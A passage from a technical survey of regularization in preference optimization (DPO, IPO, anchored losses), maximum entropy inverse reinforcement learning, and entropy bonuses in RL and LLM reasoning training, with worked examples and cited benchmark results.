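where h is the policy's margin minus the reference model's, and τ sets the strength of the regularization. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training should multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by e⁵, or about 148, and then stop.

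*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives how the margin should change during training if only two answers existed. Under DPO it grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time, while under IPO the gap between the margin and its target shrinks exponentially. In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's hovered around 5. The contrast recurred in five model families, although IPO's final margin ranged from about 0 to 8.5 on other datasets.

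Wrong labels also limit how far DPO widens the margin, because a huge margin makes the loss on each mislabelled pair huge. When Xu and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, DPO's final margin fell from 1,041 to 114, 97 and 64. Their formula predicts this pattern, but they had to fit a correction factor to match the size of the margins.

A bounded margin didn't produce better models by itself. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, IPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points below DPO on all three models that Xu and colleagues compared. They also tried *label smoothing*, which treats a small share of the labels as wrong and so creates a finite target. Smoothing raised the scores of SimPO, a method without a reference model, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, but lowered DPO's by 1.0 on average. IPO may do worse partly because it sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO*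 (2025) points out that this pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and weakens the signal from pairs with a clear difference.

Setting a target for the margin doesn't determine the absolute probabilities either. The two trained policies in the table above have the same margin and therefore the same IPO loss. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 73 for Gemma and 66 for Llama, compared with 59 and 48 under DPO. Xu and colleagues accept that one can't predict a model's quality from the margin alone when the two gradients are strongly aligned.

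### Anchoring the chosen answer

The most direct repair is to add a term that rewards the chosen answer's own probability:

total loss = margin loss − λ log π(y_w | x)

This term chooses among solutions, because it scores the first trained policy in the table better than the second. Like other weighted terms, it can be too strong. In the gradient example, the plain DPO step weights g_w and g_l equally. The chosen answer becomes more likely only if g_w gets more than 2 times the weight of g_l, and the rejected answer becomes less likely only if g_w gets less than 2.5 times the weight. Above 2.5, both answers become more likely. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which in this example gives g_w √5, or about 2.24, times the weight of g_l. Their method always satisfies both conditions for a small enough step.

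Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an anchor of this kind with two other terms. One penalizes very low probabilities for individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the rejected answer, since even a bad answer contains good grammar and some valid reasoning. The other pushes the margin up but switches off completely once it reaches 1.5. They trained three small models on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, which grades answers, and Arena-Hard, which compares them with another model's answers:

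| Model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

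SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on every model. On Arena-Hard, DPO beat it on Llama, and SLIME's leads on the other two models are within the margin of error. The anchor seems to matter most. Removing it lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing any other part left the score at 5.74 or above. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Gemma to the model unlearning good answers, but benchmark scores alone can't establish that. SimPO beat DPO on IFEval on all three of Xu and colleagues' models, so the collapse may be partly due to the settings.

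Other repairs change different parts of the loss. *ACPO* (2026) trains models that handle images and text so that most of the change falls on the rejected answer, and the chosen answer's implicit reward stays fairly steady while the margin grows. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that targets them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence. It proves that a replacement can resist displacement only if its penalty function is lowest where the policy gives an answer at least as much probability as the reference model does. The KL divergence doesn't meet this condition because its function, t log t, is lowest where the policy gives the answer about 0.37 times the reference model's probability.

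Developers can also change the data, but discarding every risky pair may waste useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and handles them with a training curriculum. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, this worked better than two versions of DPO with an added term for the chosen answer.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A chosen answer is only the better of two, so a good policy may give it less often than the reference model does. Suppose A, B and a third answer C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 3, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. At β = 1, the best policy under the KL-regularized objective gives A 20%, B 7% and C 73%. A loses half its probability because C is better. An anchor on A would hinder this improvement. Yuan and colleagues limit their concern to cases where developers know that the chosen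 answers are good or the rejected ones bad, since it is often unclear how the probabilities of answers sampled from a model still in training should change.

Razin and colleagues also say that displacement may often be benign, given how well DPO has worked for general instruction-following. In their refusal experiment, for example, both models refused more requests after training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of their similarity measure. Yet the average log-probability of the chosen refusals in those pairs fell, by 28 for Llama, which makes a typical one about a trillion times less likely. Training on the full dataset with an anchor added to DPO instead raised the average by 29 but improved refusal rates less. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so one wording can become less likely even as the model refuses more often.

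Maths problems have fewer acceptable answers than open-ended prompts do. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to worsen performance on maths and reasoning. It notes that when only a few responses are correct, probability taken from a correct solution is more likely to end up on a wrong one. An anchor is therefore most justified when someone has checked that the chosen answer is correct and few other answers would be.

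## Entropy terms in learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns from experts who sometimes take wrong turns or change their minds, just as training on preference pairs relies on chosen answers that may not be good. The margin methods described earlier look for a reward under which every expert action is best, so a few careless actions can leave them with no informative reward. Maximum entropy IRL instead looks for a model that behaves like the expert on average, and uses entropy to choose among the many models that do.

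### Matching the expert's average behaviour

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trajectory ζ, a complete path through states and actions, by its feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The success condition is that the model's average feature counts equal the expert's, f̃:

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

As in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, a model that meets this condition earns the same average reward as the expert whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Usually many distributions over paths meet it. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some paths in ways that the features don't justify.

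Suppose a driver can choose between routes of 4, 6 and 10 miles, the only feature is distance, and the driver's average is 6 miles. The driver may always take the 6-mile route, or take the 4-mile route on two-thirds of trips and the 10-mile route on the rest. The highest-entropy distribution with this average assigns the three routes probabilities of 43.6%, 34.6% and 21.8%.

To find it, we attach multipliers θ to the feature condition and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

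−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with a higher θ · f(ζ) are exponentially more likely, so Ziebart and colleagues interpret θ as the weights of a reward. In the example θ is −0.116 per mile, and the routes have rewards of −0.46, −0.69 and −1.16. In general, a program finds θ step by step. It raises a feature's weight when the expert's average exceeds the model's and lowers it in the opposite case.

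### What the recovered reward makes optimal

Matching the averages doesn't guarantee Bellman optimality. Under the recovered reward, the best policy is to always take the shortest route, which is 4 miles long and has a reward of −0.46. The mixture of routes has an average reward of −0.69, so it is optimal only if entropy also counts. Its entropy of 1.06 then raises its total to 0.37. Without the entropy term, both of the possible drivers are suboptimal, averaging 0.23 less reward per trip than the shortest route.

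How much this matters depends on why the driver averaged 6 miles. If the driver wanted the shortest route but sometimes got lost, an agent that always takes the shortest route is an improvement. If the driver always took the 6-mile route because it is scenic, the agent never takes the only route the driver wanted. In that case the model family is misspecified because its features leave out scenery, but the averages still match exactly, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

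The entropy term also makes the inferred reward depend on how many paths each option offers. Suppose an expert is equally likely to enter a corridor with one exit or a hall with ten equivalent exits. Each path through the hall is a tenth as likely as the path through the corridor, so the inferred reward is log 10, or about 2.3, higher for the corridor. An agent trained on this reward without the entropy term would always choose the corridor.

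Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 road features from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. Since roads lead to fixed places, the most probable route is also the one with the highest reward, so comparing it with the driver's route tests the reward without the entropy term. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6% and 43.1% for the other two methods. The recovered reward therefore predicted routes best, although nearly half the drivers' routes differed substantially from the predicted ones.

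### When outcomes depend on chance

For environments where actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and multiplied the exponential formula by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. Under this approximation, an action's probability is proportional to the average of exp(reward) over all the paths that begin with it.

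An average of exponentials gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing, or 0.75 on average. The average of exp(reward) is 2.72 for the safe action and 5.77 for the gamble, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of 68%. It also implies that the gamble succeeds 87% of the time, as if the agent could choose the outcome. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't bring the gamble's probability below 49.6%, so the formula can't represent an expert who nearly always chooses the safe action.

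Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a related bias to the definition of entropy. A trajectory's entropy is the sum of the randomness in the agent's actions and in the environment's responses, so maximizing it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In the example, the outcome's entropy of 0.56 raises the gamble's value from 0.75 to 1.31, above that of the safe action.

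Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed the repair. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Maximizing it subject to the same feature condition leads to a softened version of the usual equations for planning:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

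π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum is over all actions. Replacing log Σ exp with the maximum would give ordinary optimal planning. The method now takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so the gamble is worth 0.75 and is chosen with probability 44%. Gleave and Toyer note that the old and new methods are equivalent when outcomes are certain.

The repair provides a guarantee about prediction. Among models that predict using only the states reached so far, the causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. The repair doesn't restore Bellman optimality, and according to the 2010 paper, usually no optimal policy matches the expert's feature averages.

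Ziebart and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent optimizes the recovered reward without the entropy term. They simulated five flights of a helicopter trying to hover with random control errors, then built an optimal controller for the cost function their method inferred from those flights. Judged by the true cost, this controller flew better than the demonstrations, while one from a margin-based method did poorly. Their method guarantees a result at least as good as the demonstrations in this setting because the costs are quadratic. In other settings, dropping the entropy term changes the feature averages, so the guarantee of matching the expert's performance no longer holds.

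### Which rewards explain the same behaviour

The entropy model has the advantage of making rare actions informative. Under Bellman optimality, an action the expert never takes could be slightly worse than the chosen one or disastrous. If an expert who maximizes reward plus λ times entropy chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, A must be worth λ log 4 more than B. This is 1.39 when λ = 1 and 2.77 when λ = 2, so the inferred gap depends on the assumed λ.

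Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an exact description of the ambiguity that remains. If the policy gives every action some probability, the rewards that explain it are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v(s) can be any number for each state. Any two of these rewards differ by potential-based shaping, averaged over the possible next states. A problem with 100 states therefore leaves exactly 100 numbers undetermined.

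A second expert can reveal them. Suppose two experts have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives its own formula for r(s, a), and setting the two formulas equal produces linear equations in 2n unknown values, where n is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. When the experts differ only in their discount factors, a rank of n − 1 for the differences between the actions' transition tables is sufficient. The earlier example, in which one action always leads to state X and the other to Y, meets this condition.

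Some rewards can't be identified, however many experts the learner observes. If the state includes the weather, which nothing else in the environment affects, an extra 5 points on rainy days wouldn't change anyone's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that such variables always prevent identification. They also warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so a practitioner who has only estimated the transition probabilities needs a test that doesn't rely on rank.

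Another option is to choose among the remaining rewards with a prior assumption. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for a time-varying reward that changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, repeatedly finding the longest stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, a harder problem for which they rely on convex approximations. In both cases the reward must explain the expert's policy exactly, so the criterion only breaks ties. It recovers the true reward only if that reward is simple in the assumed way.

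### When the environment changes

The undetermined numbers don't affect behaviour in the expert's own environment, but they can affect it elsewhere. Suppose a left door leads to room P and a right door to room Q, and an expert uses both equally often. This could be because nothing has any reward, or because opening the left door has a reward of −5 and room P has a reward of 5, which also makes the two options equal. Now suppose the house is rebuilt so that the left door leads to Q and the right door to P. An agent with the first set of rewards is still indifferent, but an agent with the second almost always goes right, because the left door is now worth −5 and the right door 5.

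Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged only when it uses the current transitions. The second reward corrects for where the left door used to lead, and this correction is wrong after the rebuilding. Fully identifying the reward would solve the problem, but it isn't always necessary. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward consistent with two experts produces an optimal policy in a particular third environment.

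### Fitting the data and succeeding at the task

A reward can also fit the demonstrations while rewarding the wrong thing. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) calls fitting the demonstrations *data alignment* and contrasts it with *task alignment*. It defines a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking that places these above the unacceptable ones. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one.

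Suppose a courier always crosses a bridge to deliver parcels. A reward for crossing the bridge fits the recordings, but under that reward a robot that crosses the bridge all day scores higher than one that delivers every parcel through a tunnel. More recordings of the same courier wouldn't reveal the mistake. Zhou and Li also prove that learning from only a few representative demonstrations can, with high probability, produce a policy that performs badly under the expert's own reward.

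Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR) keeps every reward whose IRL score is above a threshold, instead of only the best-fitting one. It then searches this set for the reward under which the policy in training falls furthest behind a rival policy that is good at earning that reward. The policy trains to close the gap, and the search starts again. The final policy should therefore do reasonably well under every reward in the set, including a task-aligned one if the set contains any.

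In Zhou and Li's experiments, PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and on tasks that required transfer to a different environment. But we can't confirm from the demonstrations that the set contains a task-aligned reward. If the threshold is too strict, the method reduces to ordinary IRL with a single reward, and if it is too loose, no policy can do well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li treat the threshold as a setting to adjust according to results.

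### Keeping the whole set of rewards

The *feasible set* is the set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Even if a program returns the whole set, an agent in a new environment still has to decide how to act. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing approaches by how they make that decision. Some pick any feasible reward, which may not be the right one. Others minimize the largest possible loss over the set, which can make the agent too cautious and is generally hard to compute. A third group minimizes the average loss.

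A policy's long-run reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging it over many reward functions gives the same value as computing it under their mean. An agent can therefore minimize its average loss by planning with a single reward, the *centroid* of the set. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for the centroid under three models of how experts behave, including optimal behaviour and the causal entropy model.

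The centroid depends on which rewards the designer includes and their weights. In the house example, weighting the two explanations equally gives a mean reward of −2.5 for opening the left door and 2.5 for room P, so the agent goes right. Adding the mirror image of the second explanation, in which the left door has a reward of 5 and room P has a reward of −5, makes the mean zero and leaves the agent indifferent. A worst-case method would use each door half the time. The feasible set is also unbounded, because 5 could be any number, so the designer must limit it before taking a mean.

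Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Suppose one action ends a task with a single payoff, and another leads to a choice between two payoffs. If all three payoffs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the second action is best two-thirds of the time. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy equally likely before any demonstrations arrive. This suits a designer who knows nothing about the expert, but one who knows that most drivers avoid toll roads would have reason to use different weights.

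### Demonstrators with systematic mistakes

The entropy model treats an expert's mistakes as random and assumes worse actions are less common. It can therefore fail when most demonstrators make the same mistake. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that the maximum entropy method can rank the wrong action first even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect.

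A simplified version of their example has two actions, with rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1. One demonstrator chooses the right action 90% of the time, and nine others always choose the wrong one, so the right action makes up 9% of the data. If the method assumes all ten are equally reliable, it gives the wrong action a reward of 1 and the right action a reward of 0.

Kim and colleagues use a feasible set instead. For each demonstrator, someone sets an upper limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Suppose the limit is 0.1 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the nine poor ones. The poor demonstrators then rule out nothing. The good one rules out any reward that favours the wrong action by more than 0.11, because a demonstrator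 who chooses the right action 90% of the time would then lose more than 0.1.

The set still contains rewards that slightly favour the wrong action, as well as the uninformative reward that treats both alike. Kim and colleagues therefore break ties by choosing the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a poor baseline policy. If the baseline always chooses the wrong action, this selects a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. When no natural baseline exists, they suggest one that acts at random. In this example, random choice is right 50% of the time and the demonstrators only 9%, so the criterion selects a reward that favours the wrong action by 0.11. The method assumes that the baseline is substantially worse than the demonstrators, which is false here, so a designer should check this assumption before using it. Even when the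 assumption fails, as in this example, the limits keep the error much smaller than the maximum entropy method's.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible policy when both were scored by the recovered reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for maximum entropy. With 20 demonstrators, who together knew every portal, it was 0.043 for their method and 0.550 for maximum entropy.

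In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, and checked how often it scored a correct answer higher than one with at most one error. With their method, it did so 70% of the time on average. With maximum entropy, it did so 32% of the time, worse than the 50% that a constant score would achieve. Both tests use the systematic gaps in knowledge that the entropy model handles badly, so they don't show that it would perform worse when mistakes are random.

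The advantage also depends on the declared limits. If someone wrongly set a limit of 0.1 for one of the nine poor demonstrators in the two-action example, the method would rule out every reward that favours the right action by more than 0.1. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on validation data.

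## Entropy bonuses in training a policy

Maximum entropy IRL uses entropy to explain how an expert behaved. In reinforcement learning, designers also add an entropy bonus when training a policy, usually to keep it exploring. But a policy can collect more of this bonus in some states than in others. Training may then favour a state where every action gives the same poor result over one where success requires a precise action.

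### Soft values

The maximum entropy objective adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ)))]

Here α is the weight on entropy. The *soft value* of a state counts the entropy that the policy will collect from there on, as well as the reward. Under the best policy for this objective, it follows the softened planning equation from maximum causal entropy IRL, with the weight α added:

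V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

As before, Q(s, a) includes the discounted soft value of the next state. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

At α = 1, a state with a single action worth 1 has a soft value of 1. A state with four actions each worth 0 has a soft value of log 4, or 1.39, so it ranks higher even though the agent can earn nothing there. At α = 0.1, the second state's soft value is 0.14, and the first state ranks higher.

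### What the bonus is for

Besides encouraging exploration, the bonus makes the optimum unique. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) note in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that ordinary reinforcement learning always has a deterministic solution if the agent can observe the full state. When several actions tie for best, any way of dividing the probability among them is also optimal. With a positive α, the only optimal policy gives tied actions equal probability, but it also gives some probability to slightly worse actions.

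The bonus can also protect against changes in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the one trained with the bonus used many routes and often got past.

Maximizing reward plus entropy is also provably equivalent to maximizing reward in the worst case, when an adversary can see the policy and then lower some rewards within a limit. With two actions and one such limit, the adversary can lower the expected reward by 0.69 for a policy that always chooses A, by 0.19 for a policy that splits 0.8/0.2, and not at all for an even split.

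It is harder to guarantee protection against changes in how the environment responds to actions. The proof for this case requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward, which may be hard to compute without a good model of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the policy is robust only when α is fairly large. A weight small enough to do little more than break ties therefore offers little protection.

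### A problem in which the bonus selects the wrong state

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a small problem to show how the bonus can misdirect training. An agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one, and the agent then chooses again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The entropy weight is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

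An agent that maximizes reward should go to the good state and choose a number near 0. With the bonus, the bad state has the higher soft value:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 1 | −1 |
| Share of the action range that earns it | 10% | 100% |
| Entropy from spreading evenly over that share | log 0.2 = −1.61 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Soft value | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Soft value after discounting | −0.603 | −0.304 |

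The good state's reward is 2 higher than the bad state's, but its entropy is lower by log 10, or 2.30. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) The policy that maximizes the combined objective therefore goes to the bad state 57% of the time and earns an average reward of −0.15, when another policy could earn 1.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known maximum entropy algorithm, did even worse. It draws actions from a bell-shaped distribution. In the good state, this distribution has to be much narrower than the target range because actions in its tails risk the penalty of 20. This lowers the good state's discounted soft value to about −1.70, compared with −0.49 for the bad state, and SAC ended up in the bad state almost every time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

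Lowering α below about 0.87 would fix this failure, because the good state would then have the higher soft value. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing α by 10. However, no positive α is safe in every problem. At α = 0.2, the same failure occurs if the bad state has a reward above about 0.54 instead of −1. More training wouldn't fix the failure, because the bad state is the best choice under the objective SAC maximizes. Removing the randomness after training wouldn't help either, because the highest-valued action still leads to the bad state.

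### How large the loss can become

Zhang and colleagues then prove that the loss can be as large as an environment allows. They take any environment with continuous actions, pick a state, and insert a new state between it and each state that can follow it. In each new state, part of the action range leads to the original next state and the rest leads to a dead end.

The new state can have any soft value, depending on the widths of the two parts and the reward at the dead end. Suppose α = 1, leading on is worth 1, and the dead end is worth 0. If the part that leads on has a width of 0.1 and the dead-end part has a width of 10, the soft value is log(0.1e + 10), or 2.33. If both have a width of 0.1, it is −0.99. The ordinary value is 1 in both cases, because an agent that maximizes reward always chooses an action that leads on.

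A designer can therefore make the maximum entropy policy follow any distribution over actions in the chosen state without changing the ordinary optimum. Applying the construction to every state produces an environment in which the maximum entropy policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original environment, while the ordinary optimum earns as much as before. The theorem uses environments built for this purpose, so it shows that the gap can be this large but not how often large gaps occur.

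### Soft actor-critic and PPO on control tasks

Some real control tasks have a similar structure. A vehicle that is about to leave a track at high speed may have only a narrow range of useful actions, and once it has left, all its actions may be about equally bad. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with an entropy weight of 0.2, and PPO, with no bonus, on six simulated tasks using five random seeds:

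| Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|
| Keeping a fast wheeled vehicle on a path | PPO |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path by controlling each rotor | PPO |
| Controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Swinging a two-link arm upright and balancing it (Acrobot) | SAC |
| Getting around a wall to a goal (Obstacle2D) | SAC |
| Making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper) | SAC |

SAC also learned to fly a simplified quadrotor whose sideways balance needed no control. In Obstacle2D, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal brings an immediate reward. SAC's entropy bonus helped it find a way around.

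PPO and SAC differ in more than the entropy bonus. For example, SAC reuses old experience, while PPO learns from recent data. To isolate the effect of entropy, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network on SAC's experience but left entropy out of its targets. At one moment when the vehicle was drifting off the path, SAC's soft values, which include entropy, were higher for an action that took it further away. The values without entropy were higher for braking and steering back, which is what PPO did.

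Zhang and colleagues then built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that uses the plain values wherever the two sets differ greatly. It steered the vehicle back onto the path, lifted the quadrotor towards its route, and outperformed ordinary SAC on both tasks. This is the best evidence that entropy caused the failures, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. They don't offer it as a practical method, because comparing the two sets of values for every action in each state is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. A common alternative, which adjusts a single entropy weight automatically during training, helped on some of the three difficult tasks but didn't beat PPO.

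### Why a large vocabulary rewards noise

Developers also use entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker marks a language model's answers right or wrong. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. As the model grows more certain, its answers become more alike and it has less to learn from them. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the gradient of the reward can't exceed twice the policy's entropy, so learning stalls as entropy approaches zero. An entropy bonus is meant to keep entropy from falling that far.

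However, a language model chooses each token from a huge vocabulary, and very few tokens make sense at any point. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that on average fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. Suppose a model is certain of the next token. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises the entropy by 0.056. Spreading the same 1% evenly over 150,000 useless tokens raises it by 0.175, about three times as much.

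Entropy would be a poor tie-breaker even among policies that always answer correctly. The policy with the highest entropy would spread its probability evenly over all texts, up to the length limit, that end with the right answer, and nearly all of these are gibberish before the answer. A real model needs coherent reasoning to find the answer, so the added randomness is likely to lower its accuracy long before it reaches this optimum.

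A KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't direct the bonus towards sensible answers. *SAGE* (2026) derives the best policy when the objective has both terms, with weights α on entropy and β on KL divergence:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/(α + β)) exp(r(x, y)/(α + β))

If α = β, the exponent on the reference model's probability is ½, so an answer that was a million times less likely than another with the same reward becomes only a thousand times less likely, whether or not the answer makes sense.

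Long answers make the noise more harmful. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, point out that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, the probability that an answer of T tokens contains no invalid token is (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.0001, this probability is 95% at 512 tokens and 44% at 8,192. The formula underestimates accuracy when a model can recover from an invalid token.

Shen reaches a similar conclusion by bounding how much reward a policy can lose. The part of the bound that comes from the bonus is

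α(T log |A| − log N)

where |A| is the size of the vocabulary, T is the maximum length and N is the number of optimal answers. With 150,000 tokens, a length of 1,000 and one optimal answer, it is about 12 at α = 0.001. A right-or-wrong reward can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, although this doesn't prove that the bonus does harm. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, a plain bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

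### Accuracy with and without the bonus

The weight of an entropy bonus is hard to set. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a weight of 0.005. By step 40 its entropy had exploded, and it was choosing almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary and writing nonsense. A weight of 0.001 didn't cause an explosion, but it barely raised the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, from 44.2% without the bonus to 44.5%. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 28.0% on one benchmark, AIME 2024, and fell on the other four.

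Huang and colleagues tested an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and three tasks: maths problems, an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and general prompts scored by a reward model. The bonus made results worse in four of the six cases, though by less than one percentage point on maths and Countdown.

The effect also depended on the maximum length of an answer. On maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, small weights improved the smaller model's accuracy, but at 4,096 tokens and above, every weight tested reduced it. On Countdown, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens, and from 64.1% to zero at a limit of 512.

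The most successful repairs reward entropy only among plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues' best version, TRE-P, calculates entropy over the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. Shen's AEnt leaves out the least likely tokens and adjusts the bonus's weight to keep entropy within a set range. Jiang and colleagues' SIREN limits the tokens too, but applies the bonus only at the positions in an answer where the model is least certain. It is designed to keep entropy near its starting level rather than maximize it.

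| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Selective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 7B model, five maths benchmarks | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six maths benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-distilled 1.5B model, six maths benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B model, MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B model, MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
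| Huang and colleagues, 1.5B model, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B model, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |

The selective form was best in every row. Huang and colleagues also found that extending the calculation from the top two tokens to the top ten lowered accuracy on Countdown from 66.3% to 65.0%, as expected if unlikely tokens are the problem. But the gains are modest, and the inventors of each method ran the comparison themselves. *PAEC* (2026) objects that ignoring supposedly unimportant positions may discard useful information.

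Results for KL-Cov, another selective method, differ between studies, which is why independent comparisons matter. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens whose updates are likely to reduce entropy most. It beat ordinary training in all six of Huang and colleagues' cases, but scored 1.9 points below GRPO when Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), it scored 1.5 points below GRPO on maths.

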